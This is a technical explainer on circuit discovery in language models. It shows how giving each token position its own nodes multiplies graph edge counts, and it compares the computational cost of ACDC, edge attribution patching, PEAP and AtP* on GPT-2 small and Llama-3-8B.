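# How sequence length and token position multiply the cost of circuit discovery

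## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to give each token position its own nodes?

Circuit discovery is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Researchers take one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the model's computation that produces it, which they call a circuit. Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small enough to analyse piece by piece but can still handle simple English.

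A language model runs the same parts over every word of its input, so a researcher who finds that a part matters does not yet know at which word it matters. The researcher can describe the part once for the whole sentence or separately at every word. Describing it separately gives a more exact account of the mechanism but makes the search much larger.

### Tokens and the components that process them

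A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Usually, a common word is one token and a rarer word is several. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, an informal research post, Nanda notes that his first name, "Neel", is two tokens, while "Alexander" is one. In GPT-2 small, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is fourteen tokens, counting the comma.

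For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. A fourteen-token prompt therefore has fourteen residual streams. Each one starts as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its position in the sequence, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token that could come next.

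Two kinds of component take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at one token position and has no access to any other. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position the head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at position t with the keys at t and at all earlier positions, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

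output at t = W · Σ (over s ≤ t) a(t,s) · v(s), where a(t,s) = softmax over s of q(t)·k(s)/√d

Here W is a matrix learned in training, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. One position can affect another only through the sum over s, and a later token never changes what the model computes at an earlier position.

### The computation graph, pooled and position-aware

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the input of any component is a sum of earlier outputs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, use this fact to draw the model as a computation graph whose nodes are the components. An edge from one node to another means that the first node's output is part of the second node's input. Edges can skip layers because an output stays in the stream once added. An attention head has three inputs (query, key and value), so an earlier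 node can have three separate edges to the same head. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges are enough, or nearly enough, to produce the behaviour.

In a pooled graph, each component of the model is one node, and a circuit includes or excludes each edge at all token positions together. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, so its pooled graph has 156 nodes, not counting the embeddings and the output. The number of nodes is the same for a prompt of five tokens as for a prompt of five hundred.

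A position-aware graph contains a copy of every component at every token position. For the fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John, the 156 nodes become 2,184. A circuit can then keep an edge at one position while dropping the same edge at another. Each edge either connects two components at the same token through the residual stream (a within-position edge) or runs from an earlier token to a later one through an attention head (a cross-position edge). The pooled graph has no separate edge for movement between tokens, which happens inside the head's single node.

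Nodes can also be smaller than whole heads and layers. A node can be a learned feature, which is a direction in the model's activations that represents something recognisable, such as a name having appeared before. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

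### Three test tasks

Three tasks recur in the literature on token position. The best known is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) with sentences like the one about Mary and John. The correct next token is "Mary", who receives the drink, and the wrong candidate is "John", who gives it. The usual metric is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, applying sparse features to it, in part because the right answer is a single token and therefore easy to score.

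Greater-Than, from Hanna and colleagues, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid completion. The metric is the probability the model gives to valid end years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on it. All the prompts come from one template and have the same number of tokens, so a given position plays the same role in every example. The task depends heavily on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-2 splits most of these years into two pairs of digits, whereas the larger Llama-3-8B splits them into three digits followed by one and fails the task completely.

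The third task, Winobias, is a benchmark of gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, adapted it into prompts such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them ...". The doctor had too many apples, so "doctor" is correct. On such prompts, Llama-3-8B answered with the stereotyped profession 64.8% of the time and with the correct one 34.5% of the time. Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts on which the model gave the biased answer, because they wanted to find the components behind the error. Their metric is again a logit difference, here between the two professions.

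### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. The standard intervention is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. The first run uses the original prompt. The second uses a counterfactual prompt, similar in form but without the information the task depends on. For IOI this might be "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", where no name repeats; for Greater-Than it is the same sentence with "01" as the last two digits of the start year. In the third run, the researcher swaps one internal value between the two prompts, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how much the metric changes.

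Researchers can patch an edge as well as a node. Hanna and colleagues, for example, replaced the layer 10 MLP's direct contribution to the output but left what it passes to layer 11 unchanged. Patching the whole node would have mixed the two effects.

Ablating a component means removing its contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They used mean ablation instead, replacing each output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name was repeated but preserves the grammar. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred values from a counterfactual prompt, arguing that zeros and averages can both push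 the model into states it would never reach on real text.

Ablation also supplies the main test of a finished circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how closely the model's behaviour survives, a property known as faithfulness. Haklay and colleagues measure it in two ways:

- Soft faithfulness is a ratio: the metric with only the circuit intact, divided by the metric for the full model.
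- Hard faithfulness is 1 if the circuit and the full model predict the same token at the final position and 0 if they do not, averaged over the examples.

A circuit can score well on the soft measure but fail the hard one, because it can preserve most of the gap between "Mary" and "John" while ranking a third word, such as "the", above both. Haklay and colleagues consider the hard measure closer to actual behaviour, although the soft one is more common. On ratios that measure how much of such a gap is preserved, the hand-built IOI circuit scores 87%, and Hanna and colleagues report 89.5% for their Greater-Than circuit.

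Neither measure guarantees that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues compared their IOI circuit with a cruder one that left out several groups of heads. The cruder circuit's logit difference was closer to the full model's, off by 0.1 instead of 0.46. But it matched the model less closely when they knocked out further heads from both the circuit and the model, because it lacked the model's backup heads. The result also depends on which edges the test leaves intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, instead of only the selected edges, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

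### The IOI circuit at each word

The circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Different attention heads perform these steps at different tokens (in the labels below, head 4.11 is head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero).

At "went", the token after the first "John", heads 2.2 and 4.11 copy information about the preceding token. Wang and colleagues call these Previous Token Heads. At the second "John", two more groups detect the repetition. Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John", and Induction Heads attend to "went", where the Previous Token Heads have written information about the name. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition Heads read what these two groups wrote at the second "John" and change the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that those heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads,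 also at the final "to", then put most of their attention on "Mary" (0.59 on average) and copy that name to the output.

Take the route through the Induction Heads. Its steps look different in the two kinds of circuit:

| Step | Position-aware circuit | Pooled circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads supply the keys of Induction Heads | Within-position edge at "went" | One edge, kept at all fourteen tokens |
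| Induction Heads bring information forward | Cross-position edge from "went" to the second "John" | No separate edge |
| Induction Heads supply the values of S-Inhibition Heads | Within-position edge at the second "John" | One edge, kept at all fourteen tokens |
| S-Inhibition Heads bring information forward | Cross-position edge from the second "John" to the final "to" | No separate edge |
| S-Inhibition Heads change the queries of Name Mover Heads | Within-position edge at the final "to" | One edge, kept at all fourteen tokens |
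| Name Mover Heads fetch the answer | Cross-position edge from "Mary" to the final "to" | No separate edge |

The pooled circuit shows which heads feed which, but a reader would need other evidence to learn that the first connection matters at "went" and the last at the final "to". The position-aware circuit includes those positions. It also leaves out the other thirteen copies of each within-position edge, which Wang and colleagues don't use in their explanation.

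Giving each token position its own nodes also changes how large a circuit appears. The full IOI circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%. Wang and colleagues counted pairs of a head and a token position, and the same circuit contains 1.1% of those pairs.

The circuit has gaps. Wang and colleagues studied only the attention heads, leaving the MLP layers running, and skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. The evidence for which work happens at which word is stronger, because they ran many of their patching experiments at one chosen token and compared the results with where each head attends.

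### Hand-built and automatic circuits

The Greater-Than circuit has a similar division. Hanna and colleagues found that MLP layers at the end of the sentence raise the probability of later years. Those layers cannot access the start year at its earlier position, so attention heads at the final position have to copy information about it there. Researchers who trace a circuit by hand discover such facts almost automatically, because they examine particular sentences and where each head attends.

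The first widely used automatic methods dropped the distinction between token positions. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the model's output, testing edges one at a time and deleting those whose removal barely changes the prediction. They list splitting components by token position as a choice the researcher makes before the search starts, so the algorithm allows it. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced the separate tests with a gradient-based estimate for all edges at once. Haklay and colleagues point out that both methods treated a component as equally relevant at every token.

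Pooling continued after those early tools. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models. They defined edges between components, not between token positions, and state that their study therefore cannot detect specialisation at particular tokens.

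## How many edges does a prompt of a given length produce?

A pooled graph has the same number of edges for every prompt, because its size depends only on the model. Conmy and colleagues report 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, of which ACDC kept 68 for the Greater-Than task. A position-aware graph has a copy of those edges at every token, plus edges between tokens. Once a researcher has decided what counts as an edge, they can calculate both totals without running the model.

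### Counting the pooled graph

Every edge runs from a node to an input of a later node. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 36 head inputs, because each of the 12 heads has a query, a key and a value input. A head can receive input from the embedding, which counts as one node here, and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in each earlier layer. A head in layer l, counting from zero, has 1 + 13l upstream nodes. The MLP comes after the heads in its own layer, so it has 12 more upstream nodes than they do.

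| | Edges into the heads | Edges into the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 36 × 1 = 36 | 13 |
| Layer 1 | 36 × 14 = 504 | 26 |
| Layer 11 | 36 × 144 = 5,184 | 156 |
| All 12 layers | 31,320 | 1,014 |

The logits take input from the embedding and all 156 components, which adds 157 edges. The number of edges in the pooled graph, E₀, is then:

E₀ = 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

For a model with L layers and H heads in each, the same rule reads:

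E₀ = 3H·S + (S + L·H) + (1 + L·(H + 1)), where S = L + (H + 1)·L·(L − 1)/2

S is the number of nodes upstream of one head in each layer, summed over layers. The three parts of the formula count the edges into the heads, the MLPs and the logits.

This total depends on how the graph is drawn. If each head had a single input instead of three, GPT-2 small would have 11,611 edges. Treating the token and position embeddings as separate nodes would add 445 edges. The biggest decision is whether to include edges that skip layers, since the model doesn't compute these connections one by one, as Conmy and colleagues point out.

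There is some evidence that the skipping edges matter. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests every possible connection between two attention heads in GPT-2, separately for queries, keys and values. These 28,512 candidates are the head-to-head edges among the 32,491. A statistical test designed to limit false positives kept 1,051 of them. The median distance between the two heads was five layers in the connections that passed, compared with four among all the candidates. A graph that connected only neighbouring layers would miss at least half of the connections that passed.

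Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. By the rule, it has 1,592,881 edges, about 49 times as many as GPT-2 small, although it has only about seven times as many heads and MLPs (1,056 against 156). The number of edges in the pooled graph grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so searching a large model takes a lot of compute even without counting edges separately at each token position.

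Llama-3-8B's edge count is debatable because the 32 heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values. A researcher could reasonably merge the shared inputs, which would leave 805,681 edges, about half as many. The edge counts that Haklay and colleagues report for this model fit the larger, unmerged count, as the comparison with their data below shows.

### Adding the token positions

Haklay and colleagues give each token its own copy of the embedding, the components and the logits, so each of the 32,491 pooled edges appears once per token. The fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John therefore has 14 × 32,491 = 454,874 within-position edges.

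The cross-position edges connect copies of the same head at different tokens. At the final "to", a head can use information from any of the fourteen tokens, including "to" itself. At the second token, it can use information from only the first two. The number of token pairs is therefore 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, or n(n + 1)/2 for a prompt of n tokens.

For each pair, Haklay and colleagues draw three edges:

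- The key edge stands for the earlier token's part in deciding how strongly the head attends to it.
- The value edge stands for the information that the head copies from the earlier token.
- The query edge stands for the later token's side of the same comparison.

A head computes only one query at each token, but Haklay and colleagues draw a query edge for every pair of tokens because they patch the query separately for each key. They replace the query only where the head compares it with one key, and leave its comparisons with all the other keys unchanged. This lets them test whether a query matters because of "Mary" or because of "John".

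GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so each pair of tokens contributes 3 × 144 = 432 edges, and the 105 pairs in the sentence contribute 45,360. MLP layers contribute none. The whole graph for the sentence has 500,234 edges. In general, with A for the number of attention heads in the model:

E(n) = n·E₀ + 3A·n(n + 1)/2

The formula follows from Haklay and colleagues' verbal description of their graph. The n·E₀ term counts the edges within positions and grows in proportion to the prompt's length, while the rest counts the edges between positions and grows with the square of that length.

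### Checking the formula against reported counts

Haklay and colleagues report the average number of edges per prompt for each of their datasets, so we can test the formula. The last column of the table below gives the prompt length at which the formula produces the reported average.

| Dataset and model | Reported average | Multiple of the pooled graph | Implied length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
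| IOI, ABBA order, GPT-2 small | 593,474 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| IOI, BABA order, GPT-2 small | 584,783 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| IOI, ABBA order, Llama-3-8B | 25,746,710 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| IOI, BABA order, Llama-3-8B | 25,654,744 | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Winobias, correct answer first, Llama-3-8B | 33,769,271 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| Winobias, correct answer second, Llama-3-8B | 32,951,978 | 20.7 | 20.3 |

(ABBA prompts name the recipient first, as in "Mary and John … John", and BABA prompts name the recipient second.)

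The implied lengths are close to the real ones. The Winobias prompt about the doctor and the nurse has 21 tokens if each word and the full stop count as one, and the formula implies an average of 20.8 for that dataset. The version in which the second profession is correct is two tokens shorter, because its first sentence ends with "might like them" instead of "had too many of them", and its dataset has the lower average. The IOI examples that Haklay and colleagues print have 14 or 15 tokens, slightly fewer than the formula implies, but the dataset uses 15 templates, some of which may be longer.

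The same averages show that the pooled graph for Llama-3-8B counts shared keys and values separately for each query head. If it counted them only once, it would have 805,681 edges, and the IOI prompts would need to be about 30 tokens long, roughly twice their actual length, to reach 25.7 million edges.

Greater-Than should be the cleanest test of the formula, because every prompt has exactly twelve tokens and no averaging is involved. The formula gives 423,588 edges. The preprint gives the number as "423,59.0", which is missing a digit. If the missing digit is an 8 between the 5 and the 9, the intended number was 423,589, one more than the formula gives.

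Even with a digit missing, the preprint's entry begins with 423, which rules out two other readings of the graph. Haklay and colleagues include a token's link to itself in their main text, but their appendix mentions only links to later tokens. Leaving out the self-links would give 418,404 edges. Keeping them but placing a logits node only at the final token, where the prediction happens, would give 421,861.

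### When the links between tokens take over

On short prompts, most edges are within-position. At 16 tokens, cross-position edges make up about 10% of the graph for GPT-2 small and 1.6% for Llama-3-8B. The graph grows faster than in proportion to prompt length, but a researcher who tested only short prompts might not notice.

That stops being true once the two kinds of edge are equally numerous. Setting n·E₀ equal to 3A·n(n + 1)/2 gives:

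n = 2E₀/(3A) − 1

Within-position and cross-position edges are equal in number at a prompt length of about 150 tokens for GPT-2 small and about 1,040 for Llama-3-8B. These lengths are close to the number of heads and MLPs in each model (156 and 1,056). On average, about half of a model's components lie upstream of any given head, and about half of the prompt's tokens lie before any given token. Each of a head's three inputs therefore has about half as many within-position edges as the model has components, and about half as many cross-position edges as the prompt has tokens. The two counts are equal when the prompt has about as many tokens as the model has components.

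The larger model reaches the crossover at a longer prompt length only because it has so many within-position edges. At any length, it has about seven times as many cross-position edges as GPT-2 small, since it has 1,024 heads instead of 144.

The next table applies the formula to longer prompts for a model with the shape of Llama-3-8B. All the figures are calculated rather than measured. The largest average that Haklay and colleagues report is about 34 million edges.

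| Tokens in the prompt | Within-position edges | Cross-position edges | Total | Multiple of the pooled graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25.5 million | 0.4 million | 26 million | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 billion | 1,965 |
| 8,192 | 13 billion | 103 billion | 116 billion | 72,912 |
| 100,000 | 159 billion | 15.4 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 million |

The 8,192-token row is for the longest prompt Llama-3-8B can take, based on the context length listed in *Graph Linearization Methods for Reasoning on Graphs with Large Language Models* (2024). The 100,000-token row is for a hypothetical model with the same layers and heads but a longer context.

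Doubling a prompt from 16 to 32 tokens multiplies the number of edges by 2.03, while doubling it from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens multiplies the number by almost 3.8. The nth token adds its own copy of the pooled graph and 3A·n cross-position edges. For Llama-3-8B, the 8,192nd token adds 26.8 million edges, slightly more than the entire graph for a 16-token prompt contains.

Even in GPT-2 small, a prompt that fills the 1,024-token context has 260 million edges, 87% of them cross-position.

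These counts are the number of candidate edges a search has to consider. Computing time also depends on the search method.

### How the choice of graph changes the count

The formula holds for one way of drawing the graph. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the graph behind ACDC as the standard representation in circuit discovery, but also notes work that instead divides the computation into terms of the forward pass that interact through attention and value paths. A researcher who adds token positions also has to choose how to represent the movement of information between tokens.

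The simplest option is to leave out edges between token positions. Copying the pooled graph, which has E₀ edges, at each of the prompt's n tokens gives n·E₀ edges, so the count grows linearly with prompt length. But this graph cannot represent the step in which Induction Heads move information from "went" to the second "John", and the IOI circuit depends on several steps of this kind.

At the other extreme, a researcher could draw a direct edge from every node to every later-layer input at the same token and all later tokens. The graph would then have E₀·n(n + 1)/2 edges, because the pooled graph would repeat for every pair of tokens. Haklay and colleagues avoid this by passing all information between tokens through attention heads, as the model does. They represent the effect of an MLP at "Mary" on a component at the final "to" as a chain of three edges. A within-position edge runs from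 the MLP to a head at "Mary", a cross-position edge runs from there to the same head at "to", and another within-position edge runs from that head to the component.

| Way of drawing the graph | Number of edges | GPT-2 small, 14 tokens | Llama-3-8B, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | E₀ | 32,491 | 1.6 million |
| Copied at each token, no links between tokens | n·E₀ | 454,874 | 13 billion |
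| Links between tokens pass through heads | n·E₀ + 3A·n(n + 1)/2 | 500,234 | 116 billion |
| Direct edges between all pairs of tokens | E₀·n(n + 1)/2 | 3.4 million | 53 trillion |

In the graph with direct edges, each pair of tokens contributes E₀ edges instead of 3A, which is 75 times as many for GPT-2 small and 519 times as many for Llama-3-8B. Routing the links through heads doesn't prevent quadratic growth, but it makes the quadratic part far smaller. This is why cross-position edges in Llama-3-8B don't outnumber the rest until the prompt reaches about a thousand tokens.

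The direct graph is also hard to interpret. Many heads could carry information from "Mary" to "to", and a single direct edge between two components would combine all their routes. A reader would learn that one component affects another but not which head carried the information.

Routing everything through heads also loses some information. Suppose two MLPs both supply the value of a head at "went", and the head carries information from there to two later tokens. The circuit has an edge from each MLP to the head and from the head to each later token. These edges allow all four paths from an MLP to a later token, so the edge list can't show whether one MLP's contribution only matters at one of those tokens. The direct graph would have a separate edge for each path. A researcher who needs the distinction can test the specific path by hand.

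### Smaller units

The counts so far use whole heads and MLP layers. Dividing each MLP into neurons, the individual entries of its hidden layer, gives a more detailed account but many more nodes. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a paper on faster attribution methods, gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. The model has 80 layers with 32,768 neurons each, or about 2.6 million neurons, and each neuron has a separate node at every token. A 1,024-token prompt therefore produces about 2.7 billion neuron nodes.

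If the units were whole heads and MLPs, the same model and prompt would have about 5.3 million nodes, roughly 500 times fewer. Both figures grow only in proportion to prompt length, because they are counts of nodes, not of the connections between them. Kramár and colleagues scored nodes separately at each position but, according to Haklay and colleagues, did not use the scores to build position-aware circuits.

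If the nodes are neurons and we count only connections to later layers at the same token, Chinchilla 70B has about 3.4 trillion possible edges per token (calculated as 32,768² × 80 × 79/2). That is about 29 times as many as the Llama-3-8B graph has for a full 8,192-token prompt. Learned features raise a similar difficulty, which is one reason researchers usually restrict feature graphs to the features active on a particular prompt.

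## What does it cost to score every edge at every position?

The position-aware graph of an IOI prompt has about 18 times as many edges as the pooled graph, but how much longer it takes to search depends on the method. Some methods run the model again for each edge, so their running time rises with the number of edges. Others estimate the scores of all the edges from a few runs, so a larger graph mainly adds arithmetic after the runs and more scores to store.

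### Running the model once per edge

ACDC, the edge-by-edge search from Conmy and colleagues, needs a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each test. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the usual measure of the change in the prediction is KL divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions, but a task metric such as the logit difference also works.

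The table below assumes that a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds. That is a round number for illustration, not a benchmark.

| Graph | Edges | Time at 10 ms per edge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pooled | 32,491 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-2 small, average IOI prompt (ABBA order) | 593,474 | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-2 small, 1,000 tokens | 249 million | 29 days |
| Llama-3-8B, 8,192 tokens | 116 billion | 37 years |

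The search needs at most one pass per edge. Once it has deleted every edge out of a component, that component can no longer affect the output, so the search can skip the edges into it. This could avoid many tests if the circuit is sparse. But the tests are hard to run in parallel, because each deletion changes the network used in the next test.

The figures in the last two rows are still too low for a search that tests most edges, because each pass also takes longer on a longer prompt. Up to several thousand tokens, the time per pass grows roughly in proportion to prompt length, since most of the work is multiplying each token's vector by the model's weights. The number of edges grows with the square of the length once most edges connect different positions. The total time therefore grows with the cube of the length, or with the fourth power on prompts so long that attention takes up most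 of each pass.

These times are for one prompt, but Haklay and colleagues use 500 examples to find each circuit. Testing every edge of the average IOI prompt on 500 examples, one after another, would take 34 days at the same speed. Batching examples would shorten this but wouldn't reduce the amount of computation.

### Estimating every edge from three passes

Edge attribution patching, the gradient-based method of Syed and colleagues, gives an edge from component u to component v this attribution score:

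score(u → v) = (z\*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt, z\*ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and M is the metric. The gradient ∇ᵥM is the rate at which M changes as v's input changes. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum estimates how much M would change if v received u's counterfactual output.

A forward pass on the original prompt gives every zᵤ, and one on the counterfactual prompt gives every z\*ᵤ. A single backward pass from the metric gives all the gradients. Scoring all the edges therefore takes three passes, however many edges the graph has.

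The method works equally well at one token. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that proposed the gradient estimate, points out that a patch can be as large as the entire residual stream at one position or as small as one neuron at one position. In a pooled graph, patching an edge changes v's input at all n tokens together. To a first approximation, the effect on the metric is the sum of the effects at each token:

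pooled score(u → v) = Σ (over t = 1 … n) (z\*ᵤ(t) − zᵤ(t)) · ∇ᵥ(t)M

Each term in this sum is the attribution score of the within-position edge at token t. A pooled search already computes all these terms before adding them together, so keeping them separate requires almost no extra computation, but n times as much storage for scores.

*How To Do Patching Fast*, a post about the circuit-discovery library AutoCircuit, describes a common implementation that attaches a mask value to each edge. The edge carries its original value when the mask is 0 and moves towards its counterfactual value as the mask rises. The attribution score is the gradient of the output with respect to the mask, taken at 0. If all tokens share one mask value, the backward pass automatically sums over positions, but if each token has its own mask value, the same backward pass returns a separate score for each token.

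But the dot products also take compute. The residual stream in Llama-3-8B is 4,096 numbers wide, so scoring 1.59 million edges requires about 6.5 billion multiplications per token. That is a little less than one forward pass, which uses each of roughly 7.5 billion weights once per token. The number of multiplications grows linearly with prompt length and is the same for pooled and separate scores. Kramár and colleagues estimate that on Pythia 2.8B, an open model about a third the size, the dot products take more compute than the passes. But their formula counts every pair of nodes in different layers, including pairs that no edge connects, such as two queries.

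The speed comes at some cost in accuracy. A gradient at the original prompt can be a poor guide to what happens at the counterfactual, which may be far away. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) evaluates a variant with integrated gradients, known as EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z\*ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ (over k = 1 … m) ∇ᵥM at point k

Every point needs its own forward and backward pass, so with m = 5, for example, the three passes become about a dozen. This multiplier doesn't depend on prompt length. The number of dot products stays the same because the researcher can average the gradients before multiplying.

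The extra passes can make circuits much more faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that, on a subject-verb agreement task, circuits of about 250 edges had poor faithfulness when found with plain gradients and good faithfulness when found with EAP-IG or direct patching. On IOI, the smallest plain-gradient circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-built circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. These circuits were pooled across positions, so the failures don't come from splitting the graph by position. In 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposed a second-order correction to the gradient estimate.

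### Scoring the edges between tokens

The formula for edge attribution patching assumes that u and v are at the same token. Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), from Haklay and colleagues, keeps that formula for within-position edges and adds a rule for cross-position edges. For each head and each pair of tokens, PEAP calculates how a patch would change the head's output at the later token, then multiplies that change by the gradient of the metric.

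Take one head at the final token t, with an earlier token s. Write e(s) for the exponential of the head's score for s, before normalisation, and Z for the sum of these exponentials over all the tokens the head can attend to. The attention weight on s is a(t,s) = e(s)/Z. The head's output, before its output matrix, is z = Σ a(t,s)·v(s). PEAP applies three patches:

- The value patch replaces v(s) with its counterfactual v\*(s) and leaves the attention weights alone. The output changes by a(t,s)·(v\*(s) − v(s)).
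- The key patch replaces k(s), which changes the head's score for s. All the weights then shift, because they have to sum to one.
- The query patch replaces q(t), but only in its comparison with k(s). This also changes a single score.

The key and query patches lead to the same calculation. Suppose a patch changes e(s) by δ. The sum of exponentials becomes Z + δ, and the new output is (Z·z + δ·v(s)) / (Z + δ). Subtracting the old output gives:

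change in output = (v(s) − z) · δ/(Z + δ)

The output moves towards v(s) if δ is positive and away from it if δ is negative. For example, suppose the head at "to" can attend to only three tokens, with exponentials of 1 for "John", 1 for "store" and 2 for "Mary". Their sum, Z, is 4, and the weight on "Mary" is 0.5. If a patch raises the exponential for "Mary" from 2 to 6, δ is 4 and δ/(Z + δ) is 0.5. The output moves halfway from its old value to the value at "Mary", and the weight on "Mary" rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

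This shortcut makes a large difference to the cost. The equations in the PEAP paper write out the head's whole output for each patch. Someone who computed them literally would add up as many as n values for each of n(n + 1)/2 pairs, and the work would grow with the cube of the prompt's length. With the closed form, each pair needs a few dot products between vectors the passes have already produced. Write g(t) for the gradient of the metric with respect to z at token t. The dot products are:

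- q(t) with k\*(s), for the key patch
- q\*(t) with k(s), for the query patch
- g(t) with v(s), for both of those patches
- g(t) with v\*(s) − v(s), for the value patch

An ordinary attention head also does a fixed number of such operations for each pair of tokens, so scoring the cross-position edges takes about as much arithmetic as attention itself and grows with the square of the length. For a model with the shape of Llama-3-8B and an input of 8,192 tokens, the literal method takes about as much arithmetic as a thousand forward passes. The closed form takes between a quarter and a third of one pass and gives the same scores for all 103 billion edges.

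Kramár and colleagues published an equivalent identity for keys in 2024 and also used it to reduce a cubic calculation to a quadratic one. They write the change in the attention weights as δ/(Z + δ) times the difference between full attention on s and the current weights.

The PEAP paper's text could also mean that the query patch replaces the query in all its comparisons at once. But the equation replaces the query in only one comparison, and the version Haklay and colleagues published in 2025 has the same equation. The reported size of the Greater-Than graph also fits the equation, since one query edge per token instead of one per pair of tokens would give only 414,084 edges.

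Testing one comparison at a time can also produce misleading attribution scores. Suppose the counterfactual query would raise all of a head's attention scores by the same amount. Replacing the query would then do nothing, because the attention weights would stay the same. But raising only the attention score for "Mary" shifts attention towards "Mary", so that edge can receive a large attribution score. The attribution scores for the other tokens would partly offset it, and would almost cancel it if the increase were small. A high attribution score on a single query edge is therefore weak evidence that the query matters.

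### What it costs to correct the gradient

Kramár and colleagues base their position-specific node scores on attribution patching for nodes, which they call AtP. AtP multiplies the change in a node's value by the gradient at that node, and needs two forward passes and one backward pass. They found two situations in which AtP gives an important node a low score, and their corrected method, AtP\*, addresses both.

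The most common problem with queries and keys is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in the score hardly affects the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. But the counterfactual prompt may change the score by a lot. If the weight is 0.999 and the counterfactual lowers the score by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.01, but it actually falls by 0.96. AtP\* recalculates the softmax and uses the gradient only for the computation after it. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

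PEAP's key and query patches also recalculate the softmax, so they avoid this error for cross-position edges. Its within-position edges still rely on the ordinary gradient, so PEAP could score the link from "Mary" to "to" correctly but give too little weight to the components that supply the key at "Mary".

The other failure occurs when a node affects the output by several routes that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is +1. If the estimate puts the indirect effect at −9.9, the total becomes 0.1 and the node drops far down the ranking. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This step, called GradDrop, adds one backward pass per layer, or 32 for a model as deep as Llama-3-8B. Reusing intermediate results can halve that number. GradDrop corrected three large misses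 among neurons in Pythia-12B, and in two of them the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much computation AtP\* saves by counting the forward passes needed to find the most important nodes and confirm each one by direct patching. Their IOI prompt has 15 tokens, and each attention head in Pythia-12B has four nodes per token (query, key, value and output). Patching every attention node would therefore take 86,400 passes. If all the important nodes are among the 1,000 that AtP\* ranks highest, confirming them takes 1,000 passes.

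On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, AtP found the important nodes with fewer passes than alternatives such as patching nodes in blocks or patching random subsets. The corrections helped most on single prompts. For averages over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the softmax correction for attention nodes, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They also suggest patching random subsets of the remaining nodes to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

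These savings come from short prompts. The three single prompts in the experiments have 7 to 15 input tokens each. Counting forward passes also leaves out the extra time each pass takes on a longer prompt.

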